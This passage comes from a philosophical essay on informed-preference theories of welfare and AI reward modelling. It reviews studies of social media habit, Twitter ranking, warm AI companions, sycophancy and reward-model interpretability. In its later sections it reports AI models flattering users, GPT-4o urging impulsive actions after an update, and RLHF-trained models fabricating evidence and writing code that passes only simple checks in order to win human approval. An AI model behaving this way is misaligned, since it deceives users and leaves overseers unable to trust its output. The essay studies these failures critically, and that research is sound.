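In a separate treatment, Allcott and colleagues paid a random group $2.50 for every hour by which they cut their use of the apps over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. It was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that, so the apps seem to be habit-forming. Using both results in an economic model, they estimate that 31% of use, about 48 minutes a day, comes from self-control problems that habit makes worse.

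That figure depends on the model's assumptions and on an unusual sample. The participants had volunteered for a study of phone use at the start of the pandemic, and the surveys guided them in setting limits that matched their own ideal. The figure also depends on taking what people choose in advance as the standard, which could be a mistake. A man who decides at breakfast to read Proust that evening may have forgotten how tired he will be. That kind of mistake seems less likely to explain the limits, since people kept them for weeks after experiencing them.

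An informed-preference theorist can welcome these results, because many participants had a considered preference that differed from their behaviour, and on that theory an assistant should follow the considered preference. But participants varied a good deal around the averages. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report in *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment, that about 42% of participants did not want to change how much they used their phones. In the model, weak self-control accounts for less than ten minutes of daily social media use for 22% of participants, and more than a hundred minutes for 13%.

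Some of the contented 42% probably have settled desires, while others may never have thought about the matter or may have lost interest in anything else. The experiment can't distinguish these groups. It also measured minutes of use but not content, so an hour of lectures on YouTube counts the same as an hour of accident videos. The two thirds of use that the model doesn't attribute to self-control problems may be what people want, but we can't tell from this whether any of those desires are base.

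### Hostility that readers say they want

An audit of Twitter comes closer, because its participants judged what they saw. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American users for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Twitter chose the first set by predicting which tweets the person would reply to, linger on or otherwise engage with. Participants then saw the tweets in random order and said, among other things, whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

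The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the most recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the author's political opponents, by 0.24. They also made readers feel worse about their own political opponents, by 0.17. Readers rated the ranked tweets very slightly higher overall, by 0.06, but rated the political ones lower, by 0.18. In Twitter's internal tests, people had nevertheless spent more time on the site with this ranking than without it.

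The readers had just read the tweets, so they knew what was in them. More likely, angry politics holds people's attention whether or not they want it to, as a car crash does. This resembles weak self-control, though Milli and colleagues didn't check whether anyone had tried to avoid such tweets and failed.

They then built a third timeline for each person from the same twenty or so tweets. Each tweet scored 1 if the reader wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't want more. The timeline consisted of the ten highest-scoring tweets, with ties broken at random. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's ranking. It also contained less hostility, but almost entirely because it left out tweets attacking the reader's own side. The share of political tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same.

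The readers could see that a tweet expressed contempt for their opponents, and they said they wanted more like it, which is the best evidence in any of these studies for a settled base desire. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side may involve deliberate preference as well as reflex. If so, replacing clicks with considered answers won't remove that favouritism.

But the desire may be weaker than it looks. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility to the other side, such hostility fell sharply. Breaking ties only swaps tweets that a reader scored equally, so readers must have liked many of the hostile tweets no better than their replacements. Some may also have wanted the argument in a tweet and merely tolerated the contempt. And one survey answer is far from an informed preference, because nobody showed these readers how a year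 of such tweets might affect their relationships with relatives who vote differently.

Readers could also choose only from a small pool of tweets. Twitter's ranking had picked about half of that pool, so it may have contained few civil tweets from the other side. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey.

Contempt for political opponents is also aimed at other people, so it is closer to malice than to the viewer's desire. Kazeev and Phan argue that even coherent preferences can be bad to train AI on, because acting on them can damage a whole society. That may well be true of political hatred, but their argument is about harm to other people, not the good of the person who enjoys hating.

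### Wanting a companion more and liking it less

People might instead come to want an AI companion more while enjoying it less. Psychologists call these responses "wanting" and "liking", and think they diverge in addiction. Heathwood's account counts only desires that involve genuine attraction, so it implies that someone who keeps seeking what no longer appeals to him gains nothing by getting it.

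Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested this in two randomised trials with 3,534 British adults. They altered the internal activity of a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, to produce five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed interest in getting to know the user. In the main trial, 2,028 people each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

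At the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the difference had shrunk to 4 points. People with warm versions also felt sadder when conversations ended, by an average of 6 points over the month, and this difference grew. By the end, they intended more strongly to seek AI companionship, again by about 6 points. But Kirk and colleagues found no effect of warmth on emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05) or on social health (0.04, from −0.02 to 0.10). The intervals rule out anything but small average effects over a month.

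Kirk and colleagues also looked at how each person's responses changed. About 45% came to like and want their model more, while 23% wanted it more but liked it less, which the researchers treat as an early sign of dependency. They estimate that one extra person shows this pattern for every 23 who talk to a warm version instead of a cold one. The 23% figure needs some caution, because random variation will put some people in every group when they are sorted by whether two measures rose or fell. Wanting was measured by sadness at parting, and much of its rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. People also still found the warm versions more engaging at the end.

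These results seem best explained by ignorance. After the first conversation, someone with a warm version would probably have expected the pleasure to last, so their desire would fail Sidgwick's requirement that the emotional forecast be accurate. Some may also have had mistaken beliefs about the model, since the warm versions made people more inclined, by about 5 points, to believe that AI systems really are conscious. If someone wants a companion because they think it cares about them, and would lose interest on learning that it doesn't, information would correct the desire.

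However, Kirk and colleagues did not tell participants what the trial had found and ask again what they wanted, so nobody knows how many desires would have changed. Participants also had little chance to show weak self-control, because the researchers set the schedule. A wish for company also isn't base, even if a machine is a poor source of it.

To support the objection from base desires, researchers would need to find people who know the relevant facts, could stop if they chose, can still enjoy the alternatives, and want to go on with something degrading or pointless. None of these studies identifies such people, mostly because the researchers were asking other questions. One possible case is enough for the philosophical argument. But AI designers have good evidence that many people fail to follow their own considered preferences, and very little about how many of those preferences are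 base.

### Desires that the system creates

Kirk and colleagues assigned the versions at random, so the difference in how much people wanted AI companionship at the end came from the version they used. In the single-conversation trial, they found no reliable difference a month later, so the effect seems to require repeated use. A company that offered everyone a warm assistant for a month and then asked whether they wanted one would be measuring a preference it had partly produced.

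Suppose the viewer acquired his taste through his assistant. A year ago he had never watched a humiliation show and spent most evenings with friends. The assistant noticed that he had lingered over a trailer and began playing him an episode a night, and now he loves the shows. When we tell him everything relevant, including how the taste arose, he says he is glad to have it. If we had given him the same information a year ago, he would have said that he didn't want to become someone who spends his evenings this way. Neither his present answer nor his earlier one rests on a factual mistake.

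If the assistant always goes by what the man wanted before his desires changed, it will have to treat many good changes as harm. Many people love jazz only because somebody kept playing it to them, and some of them would have declined if asked beforehand. If the assistant always goes by what he wants afterwards, it again gains by instilling tastes it can easily satisfy.

If a year of watching humiliation shows has left the viewer unable to enjoy dinner with friends, his preference no longer counts under Mill's test. But he wasn't a competent judge before that year either, because he had never enjoyed a humiliation show. If he still enjoys his friends' company after the year, he is a competent judge for the first time, and the preference that counts is his preference for the shows.

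In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that designers should expect conflicts like this, because preferences are always changing and AI systems help to change them. They describe four layers of preference: immediate wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. All four can shift with age, circumstances and a person's own choices, and even how a question is framed can affect the answer. They want developers to govern how AI systems influence these changes, so that people's values develop in ways that are well informed, free from manipulation and endorsed on reflection.

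The layers do help with some cases. If the viewer valued kindness a year ago and still does, he can use that value to judge his new taste, and he may decide that the shows are making him unkind. But the year may have changed his values too. He may now think that he used to be prim, and that laughing at people does them no harm. The requirement that he endorse the change on reflection is ambiguous, because it could apply to him as he was a year ago or as he is now.

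Before playing the first episode, an assistant could ask the viewer's permission, telling him that people who watch these shows every night tend to want them more and that it can't promise he will keep enjoying them. This would keep it from shaping his tastes without his knowledge. His answer wouldn't show which life was better for him, because it would reflect the preferences he had before the change.

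Allcott and colleagues may have changed some people's desires in the opposite direction by paying them to use social media less. This looks like help for the many participants who already wanted to cut down. But some others had probably been content with their use, and then wanted less of it weeks after the payments stopped. We could not work out from facts about social media whether to count their earlier preference or their later one.

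## How reward models could show that informed preferences are not enough

To find settled base desires, researchers could compare what people reward before they know the facts, what they reward afterwards, and what they judge worth wanting. This test is a thought experiment. Researchers have tried parts of it, but nobody seems to have published a version with all three sets of judgments.

Suppose the viewer asks his assistant why a contestant on last night's show got a probability puzzle wrong. Reply A explains the puzzle. Reply B only makes fun of the contestant, an actor who chose to play the fool and will never see the reply. Reply B is useless, but it lets the viewer enjoy seeing someone belittled.

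Researchers could collect thousands of replies that vary in how useful and how belittling they are, and randomly divide raters into three groups. People in the quick group choose within seconds which of two replies they would rather get. The informed group answers the same question after learning how the shows are made and how watching them affects people's moods and friendships. The worth group learns the same facts, but says which reply is more worth wanting, regardless of what they want themselves. The researchers then train a separate reward model on each group's choices.

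The worth group has to see the same facts as the informed group, because otherwise a difference between the two might only show that one group knew less. The quick and informed models then differ in what the raters knew, and the informed and worth models differ in the question the raters asked themselves.

Researchers can train separate models on different standards. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) built recommendation systems around either people's actual preferences or what they ideally wanted, and tested them on 6,488 people. People clicked somewhat less on the recommendations based on ideal preferences, but they felt better off and thought their time was better spent. Both systems still followed what people wanted in some sense, so neither used a judgment of worth.

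### The test with invented numbers

Let usefulness have a weight of 1 in all three models, and let belittling have a weight of 1.5 in the quick model, 0.4 in the informed model and 0 in the worth model. Reply A then always scores 1, and reply B's score equals the weight of belittling. The pairwise choice rule turns the difference in scores into the probability that a rater picks B. In the quick model, B leads by 0.5, so this probability is 1/(1 + exp(−0.5)), or about 0.62. The last column adds a reply C, which explains the puzzle and also makes fun of the contestant.

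| Reward model | Weight on belittling | Chance of preferring B to A | Chance of preferring C to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 1.5 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Informed | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Worth | 0 | 0.27 | 0.50 |

Information lowers the chance of preferring B from 0.62 to 0.35. Critics and defenders of the informed-preference view can both welcome this, much as they agree that Ron should have the medicine that works. They disagree about the difference between 0.35 and 0.27, which arises because informed people still give belittling a weight of 0.4.

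The disputed gap can matter even though most informed raters already prefer A, because an assistant trained on these scores can find replies that beat both A and B. In the informed model, C scores 1.4 and A scores 1, so an assistant trained on informed ratings would tend to explain the puzzle and add a joke at the contestant's expense. The joke adds nothing to the score in the worth model.

A weight of 0 means that the judges think belittling is worthless, and the objection from base desires requires no more than that. If they thought belittling made a reply worse, the weight would be negative. At −1, C would score 0, and the judges would pick it over A only 27% of the time.

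Researchers should compare the ratios between the weights, because the probabilities also depend on how consistently people choose. If the informed raters became twice as consistent, their weights would double to 2 for usefulness and 0.8 for belittling. Their chance of picking B would fall to 0.23, below the worth group's 0.27, even though they would still want belittling as much relative to usefulness as before. Information might also change how much people value an explanation, so a real experiment would need to estimate the weight on usefulness separately for each group.

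### The parts that researchers have tried

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, came closest to comparing quick and informed ratings. They trained shopping assistants on feedback from a language model that played the customer. It gave feedback either straight after the conversation or after seeing a simulation of how the purchase turned out. One assistant trained on immediate feedback falsely told a customer that two televisions had the 8K resolution he needed, while one trained with hindsight correctly said that none of the televisions did.

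Two hundred people then tried the assistants. Those who used the assistant trained on immediate feedback rated it 3.74 out of 5 at first, but only 2.65 after learning whether the product met their requirements. Ratings of the assistant trained with hindsight hardly changed, from 3.69 to 3.71. The shoppers whose ratings fell had wanted the same thing throughout, but had been wrong about whether they were getting it. Informed-preference theories can explain this easily, but so can other theories of a person's good.

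The nearest precedent for changing the question is an experiment in *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), which studies people who treat chatbots as authorities on personal matters, such as whether to quit a job. The experiment had 198 people compare ordinary replies with replies from models trained to leave more of the judgment to the user. Participants who simply said which reply they preferred chose the less authoritative one 46% of the time. Others, who imagined that they wanted to reason about the situation for themselves, chose it 53% of the time.

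This is a shift of about 0.28 on the scale of a reward model's scores, so the invented gap of 0.4 is not absurdly large. But Cheng and colleagues told people which goal to suppose they had, and didn't ask whether it was worth having. They also didn't train separate reward models on the two sets of answers.

### What would happen as raters learned more

The researchers could repeat the test after giving people an hour, a week and then a year of information. They would need to retrain the worth model each time, because people's judgments of worth may also change as they learn.

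If the gap closed because the informed weight fell from 0.4 to 0, the desire to see people belittled would turn out to come largely from ignorance, at least among these raters. A designer could then use informed ratings without worrying much about this desire. The gap might instead close because people in the worth group came to appreciate the skill in a good put-down and their weight rose to 0.4. Critics would then have reason to wonder whether the desire was ever base.

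If the informed weight stayed at about 0.4 however much people learned, that would match what critics expect. But it could have other causes. For example, the course might leave out something important that more hours of the same material wouldn't teach, such as what it is like to be laughed at.

The worth group might also be prejudiced. A judge may say she marked B down because it was degrading when she was really put off by its slang. Asking judges for their reasons may not expose the prejudice. *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) warns against simply replacing behaviour with stated preferences, because people often know what they have intuitively decided but not how they decided it. Researchers could instead write the same mockery twice, once in slang and once in elegant verse. If the worth group gave the verse a weight of 0.4 and the slang 0, while the informed group gave both 0.4,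 the worth group's lower weight for slang would look much more like snobbery than insight.

If the gap grew because informed people came to want belittling more, ignorance would be a poor explanation of the desire. But learning about put-downs involves reading a lot of them, and people may have come to like them through exposure. The researchers could check this by giving another group the same put-downs without the facts. If that group's weight rose just as much, exposure would be the better explanation.

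Liang and colleagues also varied how much people could learn about the outcome, but only with simulated customers. Showing part of the outcome made satisfaction track real benefit better, and showing all of it aligned the two. They could measure this because they had defined the benefit in advance. For example, a customer who bought a product without the required feature scored −1, and one who bought nothing scored 0. Scoring the benefit of a put-down this way would require first taking a side in the dispute.

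Real consequences would inform people better than a briefing could. For *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Sproul and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot conversation when it ends, and again when they seem to have acted on it, for example by booking a trip. Eight people used it for two weeks and gave second ratings for 71 of 182 conversations. When their trust in an answer changed, it usually fell, often after they checked the answer against other sources. The sample was tiny, and Gebreegziabher and colleagues don't claim that the later rating is the correct one.

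The effects of enjoying mockery every night could take far longer than two weeks to appear. Kanwal and Tran point out that whether someone endorses the course their life has taken depends on when we ask. A gap that closed after one year might reopen after ten, so a researcher could say only that it had closed by a certain date.

### Separating what people want from their mistakes

Because the groups are random, the experiment could show that information caused the fall from 1.5 to 0.4, but not that it corrected a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, explain why behaviour alone can never show this. They model a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into behaviour and includes every bias and error. Even if we could predict everything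 the person would ever do, we couldn't work out from this what they wanted, because for any reward function, some planner would produce exactly that behaviour. The proof is that one possible planner produces the same behaviour whatever the reward function is.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do with this kind of problem, makes things worse. One simple explanation is that the person wants nothing and follows a fixed rule. Another is that they want to do exactly what they do at each moment, and always succeed. Once we know the behaviour, we can write down either in a few steps. A believable explanation has to include far more, such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate, and why it seems to have less effect on what they will pay for wine. So a rule that favours simplicity will tend to favour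 the silly explanations.

The raters' weights can be read in several ways for the same reason. Perhaps people want belittling at a strength of 0.4, and haste adds 1.1. Perhaps they want it at 1.5, and the briefing shames them into hiding most of this. Or perhaps they don't want it at all, and the last 0.4 is a habit that no briefing can break. All three readings predict the same ratings. Collecting judgments of worth doesn't remove the problem, because answering a question is also behaviour, and we would still have to decide how much of the answer came from prejudice or a wish to look respectable.

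Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that anyone who infers preferences needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They connect this to Hume's claim that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. They are not pessimistic, since people constantly judge one another to be irrational and often agree, which suggests that people share many of these assumptions. But people also disagree. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and even the order of questions can change how someone describes their own values.

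Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest one such assumption, that people's mistakes mostly come from sensible use of limited time and attention. If so, choices made after longer thought are better evidence of what someone wants, and we should trust the informed ratings over the quick ones. That seems reasonable to me, but it doesn't help with the last 0.4, because people still give belittling that weight after thinking for as long as the researchers allow.

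### A good reply and a good life

Raters usually judge whether a reply is good of its kind. Something can be good of its kind without being good for the person who gets it. A good cigarette, for example, is not good for the smoker. Reply B might be an excellent put-down, and a judge in the worth group could score it highly for that reason even if they think nobody should spend their evenings reading put-downs.

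Conversely, if the assistant ignored the puzzle and told the viewer that his friend was free for dinner, most raters would mark the reply down for not answering the question, even though it might do more for his life than a clear explanation of probability. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore doubt that reward models trained on such judgments can guide a system outside the context in which people made them.

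The researchers could tell the worth group to consider the viewer's life as a whole, but a single reply is a very small part of that life. Reward models also usually treat the value of a series of events as the sum of the values of its parts. A put-down every night for forty years makes 14,600 put-downs, which at 0.4 each would add up to 5,840, with the last contributing as much as the first. Someone who sees no harm in one put-down could easily object to that many. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that adding up rewards makes it hard to represent anything that depends on how events fit together, such as keeping a promise.

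Having people compare whole months of conversations would be better. But few raters would read that much, so someone would have to write summaries, and the choice of what to leave out could affect the result as much as the order of the two films did.

### Whose desire the model measures

In the informed model, the chance of preferring B to A is 0.35. This could describe a population in which everyone picks B about a third of the time, or one in which 35% of people always pick B and the rest never do. If the viewer belongs to that 35%, the pooled model greatly understates how much he wants to see people belittled. The researchers would need enough ratings from each person to estimate individual weights.

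Pooling can also change which reply ranks highest. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, pooling ratings this way amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule in which an option earns a point from each voter for every alternative they rank below it. Suppose ten people rank A, B and a feebler put-down, D. Six rank them A, B, D, and four rank them B, D, A. A gets 12 points, B gets 14 and D gets 4. B wins only because D was included, although six of the ten people prefer A to B. If the three reward models learned from different sets of replies, that alone could produce a gap between them.

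The choice of who judges worth raises a similar problem. Because the viewer sees nothing wrong with his shows, he might give belittling a weight of 0.4 on both questions if he answered them himself. There would then be no gap, but critics would still call his desire base. If other people judge worth on his behalf, a gap can appear, but it measures their disagreement with him.

Someone who enjoys put-downs but is ashamed of it might show a gap within his own answers. This would be better evidence for the critics, since it wouldn't depend on anyone else's taste. An informed-preference theorist could reply that his shame expresses another want, to stop enjoying put-downs, and that a full account of his informed preferences would include it.

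### Two readings of the same gap

Suppose the researchers dealt with all of this and still found an informed weight of 0.4 and a worth weight of 0. An informed-preference theorist could say that seeing people belittled is good for these raters to some extent, because they want it and know what they are getting. The worth weight would reflect what people admire or think dignified, which Heathwood already treats as separate from welfare. An objectivist, who thinks that whether something is worth wanting doesn't depend on what anyone wants, could say that the 0.4 reflects a base desire that information failed to remove, and that the worth model is therefore the better estimate of what is good for the raters.

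Neither the objectivist nor the theorist would have to change their mind if the numbers were different. If the worth group had also given belittling a weight of 0.4, the objectivist could say that its judges were as corrupt as everyone else. If the informed weight had fallen to 0, the theorist could say that belittling was no longer good for these people because they no longer wanted it.

So the test could tell developers what people reward and whether the desire for it survives a particular course of information. To call the surviving desire base, the objectivist must also assume that judgments of worth are a better guide to a person's good than informed wants are. The theorist must assume that nothing beyond informed wants determines a person's good. Ratings can't establish either premise, because they are evidence about a person's good only if we already have something like Petersen's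 value criterion. Researchers could ask raters which premise is true and train a fourth reward model on their answers, but they would still have to decide whether those answers were a guide to the truth.

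## What rating data and reward models have shown

Nobody has trained the quick, informed and worth models side by side, but people have rated millions of real replies, and researchers have closely studied which kinds raters prefer. Some of the results look like signs of base desires. But these results would be a problem for an informed-preference theorist only if raters knew what they were getting and still wanted it, and in many of the best-known studies they didn't know.

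### Agreement and flattery

Sycophancy is the tendency of language models to agree with users or flatter them more than the facts justify. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, traced part of it to human ratings. They took about 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a dataset Anthropic collected from crowdworkers, and had GPT-4 label the replies for features such as friendliness and agreement with the user's beliefs. Agreement was one of the best predictors of which reply the crowdworkers chose.

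Sharma and colleagues also wrote replies to 266 common misconceptions. In 95% of cases, the reward model for Claude 2 scored a persuasive reply endorsing the misconception higher than a bare correction. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the persuasive reply, but for the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time.

Raters who share a misconception can't tell that a reply endorsing it is false, so those who pick that reply may still want the truth. Flattery about someone's own conduct is harder to classify, because there is often no fact to check. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 models 2,000 Reddit posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models told the posters they weren't at fault in 51% of cases. The Decoder describes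 one example, in which someone had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up commendable.

Cheng and colleagues then tested how such replies affect people. In one experiment, 804 participants imagined being the person at fault in a quarrel and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit community. In another, 800 participants discussed a real quarrel of their own for eight rounds with a model set up either to affirm them or not to.

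Flattered participants thought they were more in the right, by about 2 points on a seven-point scale for the imagined quarrel and 1 point for their own. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends, by about 1.5 and 0.5 points respectively. But in both experiments they rated the replies 9% higher in quality, and they trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published a version of this work in *Science*, with three experiments and 2,405 participants, and again found that even one flattering conversation made people less willing to repair a relationship.

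These are intentions people reported straight afterwards, and the quarrels in the live experiment were fairly mild. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the community verdicts probably reflect American norms.

An informed-preference theorist can attribute most of this to error. Someone who asks whether he treated a friend badly usually wants to know, and participants trusted the flattering model more, which suggests that they thought its praise was fair. That model was also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, so participants had less information. Since each participant saw only one kind of reply, nobody knowingly chose praise over criticism.

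Some people might want flattery anyway. Kazeev and Phan point out that inflated opinions of our own abilities and prospects can keep us motivated and even improve our well-being. But praise seems to work mainly when we believe it. A man who knows his assistant would have praised him whatever he did will probably get much less out of it. Researchers could test this by telling half the participants, before they give their ratings, how the model was set up.

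### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI ran into the same problem with ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people were using. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. In a post that May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI said the model had flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

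One of several causes OpenAI gave was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI said this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that users' feedback can favour agreeable replies. It believed that this and the other changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

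A new signal can do this without any change to the old one. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 1.0 and a flattering reply 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.2 and 0.8. If the developers add the thumbs signal with a weight of 0.5, the honest reply still wins by 1.1 to 1.0. With a weight of 1, the flattering reply wins by 1.4 to 1.2. (These numbers are invented, and OpenAI did not publish the real weights.)

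The new model did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy and released the model. Many users complained within days.

The people who complained may not have been the people who pressed thumbs-up. Or many people may have liked agreeable replies at first and then tired of them, much as the appeal of very warm companions faded over a month in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. In that case experience was correcting the preference, as Sidgwick would have expected. We can't tell from OpenAI's account which explanation is right, because it has no figures on who complained and the update changed several things at once.

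Rating single replies is a poor way to find out what someone wants from an assistant over months. The complaints about constant flattery are some evidence that users had no settled desire for it, although users who liked it had less reason to complain.

### Ratings from people who learn more

Raters can also make mistakes when they don't have enough time to check an answer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about long passages, or its solutions to programming problems. Training on human approval made the model more convincing but no more accurate. People accepted wrong answers 24.1% more often on the reading questions and 18.3% more often on the programming problems. The trained model sometimes made up evidence for a wrong answer, or wrote faulty code that passed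 the simple tests people were likely to try.

These people wanted correct answers, so their approval of wrong ones is no evidence that their desires were bad. But a company that trained on such ratings could see its scores rise while giving people less of what they want.

A rating given before the outcome is known is partly a guess about that outcome, and an assistant can raise the rating by lying. Liang and colleagues instead used hindsight ratings for their shopping assistants, collected after simulated purchases. This removes the incentive to lie only to the extent that the simulation is accurate, because an assistant could learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes.

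The same approach might work for advice about quarrels. Kazeev and Phan would judge such advice by whether the relationship recovers instead of by how satisfied the user is with it. Researchers could ask Cheng and colleagues' participants to rate the replies again three months later, when they know whether they are still speaking to the friend. If they rated the flattering model lower than before, that would be good evidence that they had liked it because they didn't know how the quarrel would turn out.

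But Kazeev and Phan also let the user's goal determine which result counts. A man who mainly wanted to feel vindicated might lose the friend and still give the flattering model the top rating. He would be a better example for the critics than anyone in the original experiments, though his friend also suffers, which makes it harder to judge his own good separately. Hindsight would probably change little for the viewer, because he expects to enjoy his humiliation shows and does enjoy them.

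### What reward models score highest and lowest

If ratings did contain base desires, those desires might leave traces in the reward models that developers train on the ratings. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, examined ten openly available reward models, nine of them from the top twenty in a public ranking. They took a question asking for the greatest thing ever in one word and had each model score every possible one-token reply (a token is a word or part of a word). There were about 128,000 such replies for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma. They then repeated this for the best thing ever and the worst thing ever.

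Two reward models from the same developer scored words quite differently. One gave its highest scores to words such as "love", "wonder" and "hope", and its lowest to slurs and words for rape and murder. The other scored "freedom" above "love" and gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of computer code.

This doesn't show that the raters had noble desires. Asking for the greatest thing ever is closer to the question the worth group would answer than to asking people what they want. Hardly anyone thinks "humiliation" is a good answer, and the viewer might also answer "love" and still want to watch his programme.

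To compare reward models with human rankings, Christian and colleagues reworded the question to ask for the greatest single thing, person or concept. They had the models score the entries on EloEverything, a website where people see two things and choose which they rank higher. The site had about 1.8 million comparisons from 12,515 users, covering more than 7,000 entries. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly and −1 when one reverses the other. The average τ between humans and reward models was 0.29. Ignoring ties, this means that humans and a reward model would order two randomly chosen items the same way about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Between pairs of reward models, the average was 0.55, or about 78%.

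Some of the largest differences involved sex. People ranked "human sexual activity" 45th, while its average rank across the reward models was 5,913th. There was a similar gap for "Black people", which people ranked about 203rd and the models ranked 6,591st on average. Christian and colleagues suggest that training for harmlessness may explain both results. Raters reject many offensive replies that mention sex or minority groups, and the reward model may learn to give low scores to the words themselves. If so, a low score for some pleasure need not reflect anyone's considered judgment that it is base.

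The reward models were also least reliable about bad things, so their scores are least useful for deciding what isn't worth wanting. Their agreement with people was 0.19 on the hundred things people ranked highest and 0.08 on the hundred they ranked lowest. People ranked the Holocaust last, but most of the models ranked it well above last place.

EloEverything's users are volunteers who may not be typical, and they could see pictures. A reward model's scores also depend partly on the language model it was built from, so they don't come only from its raters. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) found more familiar moral content. In that study, GPT-4o described a reward model's internal features from the texts that activated them, and one feature that tracked human preference concerned privacy, respect and responsible communication.

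### Refusals, sex and jokes in the ratings

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) doubt that we can learn much about ordinary use from one-word answers, and study the ratings directly. They took seven widely used datasets and removed questions with objectively correct answers. They converted each reply in a pair into a list of numbers representing its content, and subtracted one list from the other. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds its input from a few active parts, to describe each difference using 32 features, about four of which apply to any one pair.

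A language model wrote a short description of each feature, such as "uses emojis", after looking at five pairs in which it was strong. Another checked the description on 300 other pairs. Finally, Movva and colleagues estimated the effect of each feature on people's choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α + βz + γℓ)))

Here z is the amount of the feature in A minus the amount in B, β is the feature's effect, ℓ is the difference in length, γ is the effect of length and α is a constant. The formula is the pairwise choice rule with a named feature in place of an unexplained score. On average, the features captured 67% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing.

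The table shows the features closest to base desires and some of their opposites. The last column gives the percentage-point change in a reply's win rate when it has the feature.

| Dataset | Who rated | What the reply does | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Visitors to a public site for comparing models | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | The same | Avoids sexual or intimate roleplay and description | −14 |
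| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | The same | Keeps a neutral tone without swearing | +14 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Raters for a safety dataset | Fulfils a harmful request | −34 |
| PRISM | Participants from 75 countries | Avoids inflammatory or partisan language | +9 |
| Reddit | Reddit users, by upvoting | Gives a joke or one-liner instead of guidance | +3 |
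| Reddit | The same | Gives a curt, dismissive quip without advice | −3 |

Raters in different datasets reward different things. LMArena voters mark down refusals, while raters for HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF mark down replies that go along with harmful requests. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) similarly finds that votes from public arenas, unlike the other datasets it covers, do little to encourage replies that are less harmful or that raise ethical considerations.

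Visitors to LMArena can vote for whatever they like, while crowdworkers often follow a developer's guidelines about what makes a good reply. The datasets also differ in their prompts, replies and raters, so comparing them can't show how much the guidelines mattered and doesn't replace the three-model test.

Of the data in these studies, the LMArena votes come closest to showing a settled preference for something unworthy. The voters usually wrote the request themselves and read both replies before choosing, so they weren't mistaken about what they were getting. Movva and colleagues print some of the comparisons in which the refusal feature was strongest. In one, the voter chose a story about a woman's forbidden attraction to her dog, which is close to Moore's example of a base pleasure. In another, the voter chose an interview in which a plane crash survivor hints that she has eaten her companions.

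Part of the effect must be annoyance at getting no answer, since people would also vote against a model that refused a harmless request, such as explaining how to mend a bicycle. To check this, Movva and colleagues removed every comparison in which either model refused, about 9% of the total, and the effect of avoiding sexual content did not change. But a closely related feature, producing explicit or erotic content instead of refusing, changed the win rate by only one point.

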